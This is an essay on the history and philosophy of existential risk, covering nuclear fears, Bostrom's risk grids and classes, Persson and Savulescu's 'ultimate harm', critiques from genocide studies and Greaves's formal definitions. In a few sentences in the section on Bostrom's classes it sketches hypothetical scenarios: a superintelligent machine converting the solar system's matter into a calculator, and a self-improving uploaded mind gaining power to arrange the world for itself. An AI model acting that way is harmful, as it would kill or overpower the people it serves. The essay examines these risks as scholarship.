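# Existential risk from human-made catastrophes and the concept of ultimate harm

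## How two literatures came to discuss the end of humanity

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity prematurely, or that permanently and drastically destroys its potential. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term roughly this sense in a paper he first wrote in 2001. In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu began work that led them to a neighbouring idea, ultimate harm, which means making worthwhile life on this planet forever impossible. Writers in both literatures worry about nuclear war and engineered diseases, and they worry more about what people may do to themselves than about asteroids or volcanoes. But the two literatures grew out of different questions, and their writers don't always consider the same events the worst.

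### The bomb

People told stories about the end of the world long before anyone could bring it about. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, point out that in the older stories someone almost always continues to exist, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or in the next turn of a cosmic cycle. Before people could think that humanity might end completely from natural causes, they had to believe that species die out, which the zoologist Georges Cuvier showed from the bones of mammoths and mastodons. They also had to see humans as one species among others, which Darwin's work led them to do. Novelists imagined human extinction early (Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, about the sole survivor of a plague, in 1826). Apart from the slow running down of the universe, scientists agreed on nothing that could kill everyone until the second half of the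 twentieth century.

In April 1945 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, sent President Truman a memo about the nearly finished atomic bomb. Mian and Pelopidas (2022) take the memo as evidence that those responsible for the bomb knew from the beginning that it could lead to catastrophe. Some scientists also worried that a test might ignite the Earth's atmosphere, but they quickly dismissed the idea, according to *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson 2023).

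In 1945, most people who spoke of catastrophe seem to have meant the end of cities and states rather than of humanity. In an article he began between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that "we shall all perish" unless mankind acquired some common sense. But in the worst case he described, cities were ruined and communications broken, and people survived in small farming communities, living as they had in the Dark Ages. In *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, Torres (2023) uses this passage to argue that almost nobody connected the bomb with human extinction until 1954.

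On this account, the change came from a single hydrogen bomb test, which the United States carried out at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Physicists expected a yield of about six megatons and got about fifteen. Radioactive coral dust fell over roughly 7,000 square miles and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator later died. Instruments picked up traces of it in Australia, India, the United States and Europe. An atomic bomb kills people in the city it hits, but fallout on this scale drifts, so a war between two countries might poison people who had no part in it and lived far from any target.

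Torres's date of 1954 needs a small correction. Arms Control Wonk (2017) quotes an editorial from nine days after the bombing of Nagasaki, whose writer asks how long man has before "the ultimate in self-destruction—extinction". One editorial is compatible with "almost nobody" fearing extinction before 1954, but it suggests that a few people already did and that the fear spread that year.

Russell changed his mind. He signed *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) with Albert Einstein and nine other scientists, and it led to the Pugwash conferences, a long series of scientists' meetings on nuclear arms. The signatories wrote that if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, the world might recover within a few centuries, and they counted this among "the minor disasters". A war with hydrogen bombs, however, "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". In a BBC talk seven months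 earlier, Russell had said "quite likely". The manifesto is more careful throughout, and concedes that no expert calls the worst results certain. It already draws the distinction on which Bostrom later built, between a loss from which humanity could recover and one from which it couldn't.

For decades, few people extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted on the EA Forum, observes that existential risk was a highly influential idea in the twentieth century, but because one risk dominated, "it all happened under the banner of nuclear war."

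### From a few governments to many hands

Very few people could use the bomb, which was reassuring. Around the turn of the century, several writers began to doubt that the next dangerous technology would be limited to so few. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie published a book on the science and ethics of human extinction, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy caused a stir with a magazine article on why the future might not need us. The best-known warning was *Our Final Century* (2003), by the cosmologist Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal.

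In an article accompanying the book, Rees imagined ordinary citizens with the destructive power that only the leaders of the nuclear superpowers had held before. With "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", one person's irrationality or mistake could kill everyone. He doubted the world would ever get that far. Long before then, he thought, millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day, and if that happened often enough, society might corrode and regress.

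Rees thought the most likely outcome was a decline of civilisation, which readers have often missed. A subtitle presented his famous fifty-fifty odds as a threat to "humanity's survival", but the sentence in the book is about whether "our present civilisation on earth" will last the century. *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003) quotes this sentence and expresses doubt about it. Even odds for civilisation are alarming, but they are a much weaker claim than even odds for the survival of the species.

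An experiment with mice shows why biology in particular worried people. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and unintentionally produced a strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the work in the open literature. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) cites the case and adds that it is hard to see how anyone could contain such information once an open research programme has produced it.

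Rees later bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. An accident would count the same as an attack. The period had ended, but the $400 bet was still unsettled, when UnHerd wrote about it.

### Two questions

When Bostrom was a graduate student in London in the mid-1990s, people talked about extinction, he told a reporter for The New Republic's *Apocalypse Soon*, "but not about ways of thinking about permanently destroying our future." He found like-minded people on the mailing lists of the transhumanists, who hoped to transform the human condition through technology and who were, he conceded, "mainly crackpots". If you think technology could carry humanity far beyond its present state, then getting stuck would be an enormous loss even if nobody died.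 Beard and Torres accordingly describe the first phase of research on existential risk as an outgrowth of transhumanism.

Bostrom's paper, and much of the literature after it, tries to settle which risks matter most. He listed the possible causes of sudden extinction he could think of in rough order of likelihood. The malicious use of self-replicating nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second, with badly programmed superintelligence and engineered viruses a little further down and asteroids near the bottom. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Hardly anyone else was drawing up such a list, and he complained that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about existential risk. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with existential risk as one of its main subjects.

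Persson and Savulescu came to the subject of the end of humanity through medical ethics. Bioethicists were debating cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, implants or genetic changes to make people cleverer, and in 2008 the two philosophers gave a reason for caution. Cleverer people would speed up science, which would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. In a population of billions, a few people will want to use such weapons. They concluded that scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, at least until people become morally better.

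*Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu 2011) restates the underlying claim about human nature. For nearly all of their history, humans lived in groups small enough for everybody to know everybody, with tools that affected only the immediate surroundings and the immediate future. Their moral feelings suit those conditions, but they now live in huge societies and can alter the whole planet for a very long time. A few states gained the power to destroy the world in the mid-twentieth century. Citing Rees, Persson and Savulescu write that perhaps millions of people will gain it this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. They think that human morality as it stands can't handle modern technology and that education alone probably won't fix this, so they call for research into moral bioenhancement, the strengthening of moral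 motivation by biomedical means.

Persson and Savulescu call the mismatch a hypothesis, based on evidence from evolutionary biology and psychology. Their critic John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, finds them "pessimistic, to the point of paranoia" about cognitive enhancement and thinks they want it put on hold. They reply that they never asked for a halt, and that the search for moral enhancement may itself need the faster science that cognitive enhancement could bring. The exchange leaves their account of moral psychology largely unchanged, though they agree with Harris that incompetence and negligence can be just as dangerous as wickedness. *Unfit for the Future* (Savulescu and Persson 2012) extends the worry to how little people care about distant strangers and later generations, which makes a slow harm such as climate change part of the same problem as a terrorist with a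 virus.

The two literatures had personal ties. Savulescu and Bostrom co-edited a book on human enhancement, which *Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008) introduces. Still, one can accept Bostrom's answer without accepting Persson and Savulescu's. For example, someone might consider engineered viruses the greatest danger and think the remedy is to run laboratories better rather than to change people.

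### The basic terms

A risk has a probability and a magnitude. Bicycle theft is quite likely in some cities, but the owner can replace the bicycle, whereas a house fire is rare and ruinous. Bostrom divides magnitude into the number of people at risk and how badly each would suffer. He uses "probability" to mean the best estimate anyone can make at the time, so he counts the first atomic test as the first man-made existential risk, even though physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. He likewise includes nuclear war because nobody can be sure that anyone would survive it. Torres writes, without naming them, that the most recent studies suggest some people would.

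Expected value combines the two parts by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If a dam has a 1 in 100 chance of bursting this year and would kill 1,000 people, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 lives. Suppose four people are also certain to die this year at a nearby road junction. If the town can afford to fix only one of them, expected value favours fixing the dam, although the dam will very probably hold. The method gives stranger results with larger numbers. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected loss of 8,000 lives, so it outranks a disaster that is certain to kill 5,000. Much of the argument about existential risk is about whether to trust expected value when the probabilities are tiny and the possible losses are enormous.

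Natural risks, such as an asteroid strike, arise without human involvement. Human-made (or anthropogenic) risks arise from human activity, whether through accident, negligence or intent. The mousepox virus was an accident, while the forgotten vials of smallpox found in a research centre near Washington in 2014 were a case of negligence. The border between natural and human-made risks isn't sharp, because a new disease may come from nature and then spread round the world by aeroplane.

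A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe damage worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed everybody would be both a global and an existential catastrophe, while one that killed one person in ten on every continent would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

People often confuse three quite different outcomes. Civilisational collapse is the large-scale loss of complex society, much like the scattered farming communities Russell described in 1945. Society may then recover, as the manifesto's signatories thought possible after the loss of great cities. It may also never recover. Bostrom suggests that survivors might find the easily mined coal, oil and metals already gone.

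Extinction means no humans remain. It could follow a long collapse, or a virus could kill everyone while the power stations were still running.

The loss of worthwhile life is different from both the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. Persson and Savulescu treat a life as worthwhile if it is at least better than non-existence. If a regime kept billions of people alive in orderly cities, in constant pain and with no prospect of an end, civilisation and humanity would survive, but nobody there would have a life worth living. Russell's farmers have lost civilisation but may have good lives. If humans died out, other animals might still have lives that were good for them.

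How bad extinction would be depends heavily on how we should count people who don't exist yet. Totalism is the view that an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in all lives ever lived. If a couple have a happy child and nobody else gains or loses by it, a totalist says the world is better for it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and if the couple had stayed childless, there would have been no child for whom that was worse. Now suppose everyone alive became infertile tomorrow but still lived a long and contented life. A totalist would see a vast loss in all the good lives that would have followed. On the person-affecting view, this outcome isn't worse at all if it is worse for nobody. Most ways for humanity to end would be far more violent and are bad on both views, but the views differ on how much of the loss lies in the deaths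 of people now living.

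## Bostrom's definition and classes of existential risk

### Two grids

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom explained existential risk by sorting risks into six categories according to their scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, a category that Bostrom marked only with an X.

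A terminal disaster either kills its victims or permanently and greatly reduces their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Bostrom counts severe brain damage or a lifetime in prison as terminal for a person, and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people. An event that leaves billions alive can therefore still belong in the box marked X, for existential risk.

The same event can belong to two of Bostrom's classes. He would call a decade of world rule by a Nazi-style regime globally endurable, because humanity could eventually recover, though it would be terminal for the groups the regime persecuted. He says much the same about a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which could be terminal for the cities it hit but wouldn't destroy humanity's potential.

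Bostrom expanded this grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He renamed intensity "severity" and terminal "crushing", and added a column for harms that people would barely notice. He also extended scope across time, adding trans-generational risks, which affect humanity for many generations, and pan-generational risks, which affect all or almost all future generations.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
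|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | Loss of one original Picasso | Destruction of cultural heritage | X (existential risk) |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one species of beetle | A dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |

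If two risks are equally probable, the one nearer the top right of Bostrom's chart is more serious. The chart includes ageing, which Bostrom treats as a crushing harm to many generations but not to all of them, presumably because he expects that medicine will eventually end it.

He also mentions, but does not explore, a further category on each axis. A "cosmic" catastrophe would also ruin the chances of intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, and a "hellish" one would put people in states much worse than death.

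### The words of the definition

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he redefined it as one that threatens such life with "premature extinction" or with "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

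Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "the human species". He uses "intelligent" to mean able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He sees no reason to suppose that species boundaries determine what we should value. He says it might be a very good thing if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us. In *Existential Risks FAQ*, Bostrom (2013) accepts that humans might even replace themselves with intelligent machines without catastrophe, though it could be a catastrophe if the machines had far worse lives than ours.

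Bostrom's definition is slightly unclear because it refers broadly to intelligent life from Earth, not only to humans. Suppose a virus kills every human being, and another intelligent species evolves ten million years later. Intelligent life from Earth would then exist again. Bostrom still counts this as an existential catastrophe because he counts every premature extinction of humanity as one. He adds that such a species might never appear, especially if the disaster also killed the great apes, and that it might have little of what we have reason to value. These are good reasons to fear human extinction, but the wording of the definition alone doesn't determine whether this case qualifies.

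Bostrom added the word "premature" to his definition in 2013. It means before technological maturity, the point at which humanity has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever feasibly have. Humanity can't last for ever, since the universe will run down. If our descendants die out then and have realised a reasonably large part of their potential, Bostrom calls it an existential success. He had already made this exception in 2002, but without a term for it.

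Bostrom's definition requires the loss to be permanent, which excludes most of the disasters people can name. A worldwide dark age that ended after five centuries would not qualify, however horrible it was. Bostrom is thinking on an astronomical timescale, and he describes a delay of several million years on the way to a good future as "brief". Nobody living through a collapse could be sure whether it was permanent, so the definition is much easier to apply to imagined futures than to an event in progress.

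Bostrom doesn't specify how large a loss must be to count as "drastic". He writes of outcomes that realise only a small part of the value humanity could have realised. Presumably a future that fell ninety-nine per cent short would count and one that fell one per cent short wouldn't.

"Potential" means what humanity could achieve, which may be far more than anyone expects. In the FAQ, Bostrom compares losing it to a person receiving a life sentence or suffering severe brain damage. The comparison helps because a prisoner who has lost their potential may still live for decades and have good days. We can tell roughly what the prisoner has lost because we know roughly what a free life looks like, but to say what humanity would lose, we need a view about what it ought to become.

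### The fear at the first atomic test

Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific leader of the atomic bomb project, ordered a study of whether the first test could ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks the report may be the first quantitative assessment of the risk of human extinction. He counts the test as an existential risk although the fear turned out to be groundless.

His reason is that people can only act on what they know. If you can't tell whether there is a hungry lion in a cave, the cave is unsafe for you, even if it turns out to have been empty. In 2013 Bostrom described the relevant probability as something like the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer should have given the evidence available at the time, so a risk isn't simply whatever someone fears.

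How large was the risk on the morning of the test? One might think it was as small as the scientists' calculations implied. Bostrom, drawing on work by Toby Ord and two colleagues, explains why this can be a mistake. The calculation itself may contain an error. If X is the disaster and A is the analysis, then:

P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

Suppose the analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand has a serious flaw, and if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the total risk. That is ten thousand times the figure in the analysis, so almost all the danger comes from the possibility that the scientists were wrong. These numbers are invented. In a real case, somebody has to guess how likely a flaw is and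 how likely disaster would be if there were one, and both are hard to guess well.

On this view, a risk can disappear because people learn something, even if nothing physical has changed. It also means past generations may have faced existential risks that we'd now dismiss. Bostrom concedes that people who lived through plagues and saw comets pass close by may not have been unreasonable to think the end was near. He wonders whether the same is true of some believers in a religious doomsday. He prefers to call the atomic bomb the first clear-cut scientific case of existential risk.

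### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002 Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". In a bang, intelligent life that originated on Earth goes extinct relatively suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. In one of his examples, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

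In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", by which Bostrom means a society whose people have gained much greater mental and physical powers and much longer lives through technology. For example, a world government might stop all technological progress and use surveillance or mind control to make itself impossible to overthrow. He mentions Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as the familiar version of this scenario.

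A shriek is a posthuman world that contains only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. For example, scientists might copy one person's mind into a computer, where it could run faster and improve itself. Each improvement would make the next one easier, and the mind could gain enough power to arrange the world to suit itself before anyone else caught up.

In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, away from everything we value. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) is devoted to such scenarios, and Bostrom had outlined the mechanism in an appendix two years earlier. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so they could evolve very fast. Some of these minds, whom he calls hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on activities that bring no economic return, perhaps including play, while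 others would put everything into growth.

If property rights held perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they had, although their share of the total would shrink. Otherwise the more efficient minds, which might not be conscious, would drive them out. Taxing the efficient minds could protect the hobbyists, but societies without the tax would outcompete those with it. Bostrom therefore thinks the only remedy may be a "singleton", a single agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government.

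Bostrom offers this as a suggestive story rather than a proof. It also assumes that what we value would be a serious handicap in competition, which may not be true. As he points out, play evolved in humans and other primates, presumably because it was useful.

### The classes of 2013

Bostrom replaced his four classes in stages. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he discussed extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity as four families of possible futures. In 2013, he put collapse and plateau in a single class and dropped the class names he had taken from T. S. Eliot.

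| Class in 2002 | Nearest class in 2013 | Subclasses in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Bang: sudden extinction | Human extinction: humanity dies out before technological maturity | None |
| Crunch: human life goes on but never becomes posthuman | Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse |
| Shriek: a posthuman world with very little of what is desirable | Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a dismal way that nobody can put right | Unconsummated realisation, ephemeral realisation |
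| Whimper: a posthuman world that gradually loses what we value | Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good | None |

Bostrom says that anyone positing an unrecovered collapse has to explain why the survivors wouldn't rebuild. One possible reason is that someone has discovered how a tiny group can bring down a civilisation, and nobody can erase the knowledge. Plateauing means progress levels off far below maturity, for example because a stable world regime blocks it.

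Recurrent collapse needs an unusual cause. It must be strong enough to destroy civilisation every time but too weak to kill everybody, and it must be able to return even though each new civilisation tries to learn from the last. Bostrom doubts that such a cycle could go on indefinitely, because the longer it lasts, the more likely humanity is to either reach maturity or collapse permanently.

In unconsummated realisation, humanity develops mature technology but fails to use it well. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines have replaced people but have no conscious experience. This civilisation might be immensely rich, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it. Ephemeral realisation starts well but cannot last. For example, humanity might split permanently into factions that waste the resources of space in a race to claim them.

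In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity in good shape but a later disaster ruins its prospects, perhaps through a hostile civilisation from another planet. Bostrom thinks this may be very unlikely, since people would by then live on many worlds and have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. He includes the class for completeness, because people alive today can do little about it except help humanity reach maturity in good shape.

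The 2002 classes don't match the 2013 ones exactly. A bang had to be sudden, so no 2002 class covered ordinary humans dying out slowly, for instance through falling fertility, which Bostrom mentioned only to dismiss as too unlikely. The 2013 extinction class covers both slow and fast extinction. Whimpers are now divided between two classes. Evolution that wears away everything of value comes under ephemeral realisation, because the problem was there from the start, while defeat by aliens comes under subsequent ruination.

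The classes still overlap somewhat. A society that stagnates until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now, will probably go extinct before it reaches maturity, so it fits both of the first two classes.

### From posthumanity to technological maturity

The larger change is in what humanity has to reach. In Bostrom's 2002 account, humanity avoided a crunch only by becoming posthuman, whereas the 2013 test is what its civilisation is able to do. Bostrom suggests that a mature civilisation could settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build conscious minds on computers. It needs only the ability to do these things easily and quickly, whether or not it chooses to.

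Suppose a society of people just like us had all these powers but chose to go on living for about eighty years in unaltered bodies. It would have suffered a crunch by Bostrom's 2002 standard. By his 2013 standard it would have reached technological maturity, and the remaining question would be whether it had used that maturity so badly that its future counted as dismally flawed. People who don't share Bostrom's hopes for human enhancement can accept the 2013 standard more easily. He still holds those hopes, however, and writes that permanently closing off any possibility of transforming human nature may itself be an existential catastrophe.

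### Whether a catastrophe has to be bad

Bostrom's 2002 concept of a bang includes the modest value judgement that being alive is not worse than not existing. In Greek myth, Silenus tells King Midas that it is best never to have been born. Bostrom wrote that if Silenus was right, and humanity recognised this and chose to end itself, we shouldn't count that as an existential disaster.

By 2013 Bostrom had dropped the assumption. He now counts every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe, including any that some theories of value would judge fairly benign. He thinks most of them would be bad, but his definition doesn't require them to be bad all things considered. An existential catastrophe might even be a blessing if it prevented a worse one, for example if a plague killed everybody the year before a tyrant would have condemned them to endless torture.

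Bostrom defines extinction and stagnation in purely descriptive terms, so people who disagree about the value of human life can still agree on whether either has happened. Identifying flawed realisation or subsequent ruination requires a judgement about what is worth having. Bostrom compares the concept of existential risk to that of democracy. A jar of pebbles is plainly not a democracy, but in other cases we can't decide without taking a stand on what matters. Likewise, nearly everyone would agree that humanity had wasted its potential if only a few people remained, living miserably in a ruined ecosystem and surrounded by powerful technology that no one used.

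In 2002, Bostrom raised a much harder puzzle, which he left open. Most people very much want not to die, so perhaps a good future should include as many as possible of the people now alive. In that case, he observed, even a smooth passage to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a shriek, because nearly everyone alive today would have died by then.

Bostrom later treated doubts about value like doubts about fact. Even if we know exactly what will happen, we may count it as an existential risk if we can reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, whether or not anything would in fact be wrong with it. Suppose a perfectly reliable genie offered to give humanity any future it wanted, and everyone agreed on one. The result would be certain, but humanity might still have chosen badly.

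### Genocide, war and the word "endurable"

*Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom's grid as callous. By the grid's standard, the world wars, the enslavement of whole peoples and AIDS were not existential events. The chapter objects in particular to a 2002 passage in which he calls the worst catastrophes in history "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". It also objects to a 2013 graph of world population over the last century, which he published to point out that the world wars and the Holocaust scarcely register on it. It argues that he comes close to excusing such suffering because something called humanity survived it.

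Bostrom had already answered part of this criticism. He wrote that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or minor, and he puts genocide in the most severe column of both grids, not the endurable one. His passage about ripples is harder to defend, because he claims there, without giving figures, that these catastrophes haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. He doesn't need this claim, since his definition excludes any event from which humanity can recover.

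The critics quote the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who says that Indigenous peoples have already been through the ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and loss of culture that others fear from climate change. His point exposes a weakness in Bostrom's 2013 grid, which uses one axis for both how many people a disaster affects and how long it lasts. The destruction of a people is local and permanent, and the grid has no place for such a harm. Genocide therefore sits one row below a short-lived global tyranny, so the tyranny counts as more serious if the two are equally likely.

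The critics also argue that genocide belongs among the existential risks, because those who commit it want to change the human condition permanently. They cite Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. A regime that achieved this everywhere and permanently would fit Bostrom's definition, and he lists repressive world governments among his scenarios. No past genocide has done this, but some people have wanted to and had the means to begin, so anyone who fears a permanent tyranny has good reason to study the history of genocide.

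The critics say that students of existential risk have largely overlooked a substantial body of relevant work. Bostrom had earlier complained that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on existential risks, and in 2013 he supported this with a database search that found far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. When the critics searched the same database in March 2020, they found 100 papers on human extinction, 2,103 on dung beetles and 7,166 on genocide. The genocide count supports the critics' complaint, although the extinction count suggests that Bostrom was still right about how few people study extinction itself.

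### The comfortable plateau

Bostrom classifies plateauing as a form of permanent stagnation and considers the resulting loss comparable in seriousness to extinction. Humanity would plateau if it settled at a level of development somewhat above today's and stayed there until the Earth became uninhabitable, even if nobody went hungry, medicine was good, wars had stopped, and people went on making art and raising children.

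The critique *Endgame Philosophy* says it "boggles the human mind" to treat merely remaining human as an existential threat. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the chance of an "okay" outcome, but the paper remarks that he does not count merely being okay as an okay outcome. It also doubts that technology is the right measure of progress. Picasso supposedly said of the cave paintings at Lascaux that "we have invented nothing", and nobody thinks less of the paintings because their makers lacked metal tools.

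Bostrom argued in 2002 that we shouldn't blame technology for existential risk, because without technology we would be certain to suffer an existential disaster. This is true only because he defines the failure to develop technology as a disaster, so the argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that definition.

His later arguments are better. A technologically mature civilisation could support an astronomical number of long and fulfilling lives, partly because it could draw on resources far beyond the Earth. For a totalist, even a very pleasant plateau would therefore mean losing almost all the value the future could have had. Bostrom says he assumes such a view for simplicity, and someone with a person-affecting view can reject that assumption.

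Bostrom also has an argument that depends less on totalism. We may be badly confused about what is worth wanting, so he thinks we should try to give our descendants more knowledge, better judgement and more ways to act on what they learn, without corrupting their values. Mature technology would widen their choices, and they could leave it unused. But he thinks the shortest route to technological maturity may not be the best, because some technologies may be fatal to a civilisation that gets them before it has enough insight and coordination.

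Bostrom also looks for support outside utilitarianism. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe loyalty to a shared human project that includes a more just society, the arts, the search for knowledge and the lives of our grandchildren. Extinction would end that project. On a comfortable plateau, part of the search for knowledge would be cut short but most of the rest of the project could continue, so Adams's view gives much less reason to call a plateau a catastrophe.

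The argument about keeping options open is strong against a regime that forbids progress forever, because such a regime takes the choice away from everyone born later. It is much weaker against a society that remains free to progress but in which each generation decides not to. Bostrom's general definition requires the destruction of potential, while his class of permanent stagnation requires only that humanity never reaches maturity. A society that keeps choosing not to progress clearly meets the second condition but arguably not the first, since it may have only left its potential unused. Bostrom doesn't say which condition should decide the case.

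## Later attempts to make the definition exact

Bostrom left undecided the case of a society that could progress but chooses not to in every generation. The answer depends on whether such a society has lost its potential or merely failed to use it, and he never defined "potential" precisely. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveyed possible definitions of existential catastrophe and tested each on difficult cases. She calls the survey opinionated and concedes that several of its arguments aren't conclusive. Mostly she wants people to be clear about which definition they are using.

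### Extinction and what it misses

Like Bostrom, Greaves rejects defining an existential catastrophe simply as human extinction, because humanity must die out eventually and might give way to worthy successors before then. She requires these successors to be sentient as well as intelligent.

Greaves's formulation is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She counts life that originated on Earth, wherever it now lives, rather than only life on Earth, because nothing terrible need have happened if people had moved to equally good homes on other planets before Earth became uninhabitable. She excludes unrelated aliens because a thriving civilisation in another galaxy would not make our extinction any less of a loss.

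This definition is clear, but it leaves out the collapses without recovery and the permanent tyrannies on Bostrom's list. It also leaves out one of Greaves's own examples, in which climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support but does not hasten extinction.

A definition that counts only extinction can also put the catastrophe at the wrong moment. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine an inescapable regime that rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture and everyone dies. Under this definition the eruption is the catastrophe, although the regime had done most of the damage long before.

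One could stretch the word "extinction" to cover such cases. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, describes a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason, and a last couple who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. The species survives in both cases, yet she suspects many people would say that humanity was over. She explores the idea that humanity consists of human abilities, achievements and flourishing rather than human bodies. Extinction in this sense would include several of the disasters that the ordinary definition leaves out, but the definition would lose its main attraction, which is that we can easily tell whether it applies.

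Not everyone thinks extinction would be very bad. Besides people with person-affecting views, Greaves mentions those who give relieving suffering a strong priority over creating happiness, and those who think humans do more harm to other animals than their own lives are worth. For the rest of her survey, she assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad and defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad or worse. Anyone who rejects that assumption needs a different benchmark.

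### The value actually lost

We can judge how bad an event is ex post, by what came of it, or ex ante, by what one should have expected beforehand. On the ex post definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. On a scale where such an extinction scores 0 and a long, good future scores 100, an event that leaves us with a future worth 5 has destroyed 95 per cent of the value.

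Nobody living through such an event could be certain that it was an existential catastrophe. If a dictator seized the world with machinery that seemed unbeatable, people would naturally call it one, but they would have to withdraw that description if the regime later fell. They could still talk sensibly about existential risk, because risk is a matter of probability. Anything that made such a takeover less likely would reduce the chance of losing most of the future.

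In a stranger case from Greaves, helping somebody across the road counts as an existential catastrophe on the ex post definition. The small delay changes who meets whom and when, so different children are born, and a century later one of their descendants sets up a permanent world tyranny. The road, the change in who exists and the tyranny are from Greaves, and the family history is added here as an illustration.

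She finds this "arguably a little strange" but not obviously wrong. It wouldn't follow that we should spend money stopping people from helping each other across roads, because for all anyone could know, refusing to help was just as likely to lead to tyranny.

One way to exclude the road-crossing is to say that it only caused a catastrophe and wasn't one itself. We count the Boxing Day tsunami as a catastrophe partly because the deaths were part of it. But if we count only the harm inside an event, we also exclude the central cases, because most of what makes extinction or a permanent tyranny so bad, on Greaves's account, lies in the ages that follow. We could instead count only the effects that someone could reasonably have predicted. That excludes the road-crossing, but it is close to judging events by their prospects, and she thinks it simpler to do so openly.

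### The value one should have expected

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed this in 2015, when they counted any event that destroys "a large fraction of expected value" as an existential catastrophe. Their example was a regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. If that chance is 5 per cent, a good future is worth 100 and a permanent regime is worth nothing, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5. If escape later becomes impossible, expected value falls from 5 to 0. They count the takeover and the later loss as two existential catastrophes, since each destroys most of the expected value that remained.

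Greaves writes the test as an inequality. An event is an existential catastrophe if

EV before − EV given the event > α × (EV before − EV given immediate painless extinction)

where EV is expected value and α is whatever we mean by "a large fraction". She suggests 90 per cent and says that 50 would also be reasonable. An event that cut expected value from 100 to 30 would therefore count at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. She doesn't mind this, because the ordinary idea of a catastrophe is vague in the same way.

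The choice of probabilities matters more. If we use a person's actual confidence, an event could count as an existential catastrophe just because it made someone more pessimistic about the future. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a person's evidence supports each outcome. Two people with different evidence may then disagree about whether the same event is an existential catastrophe.

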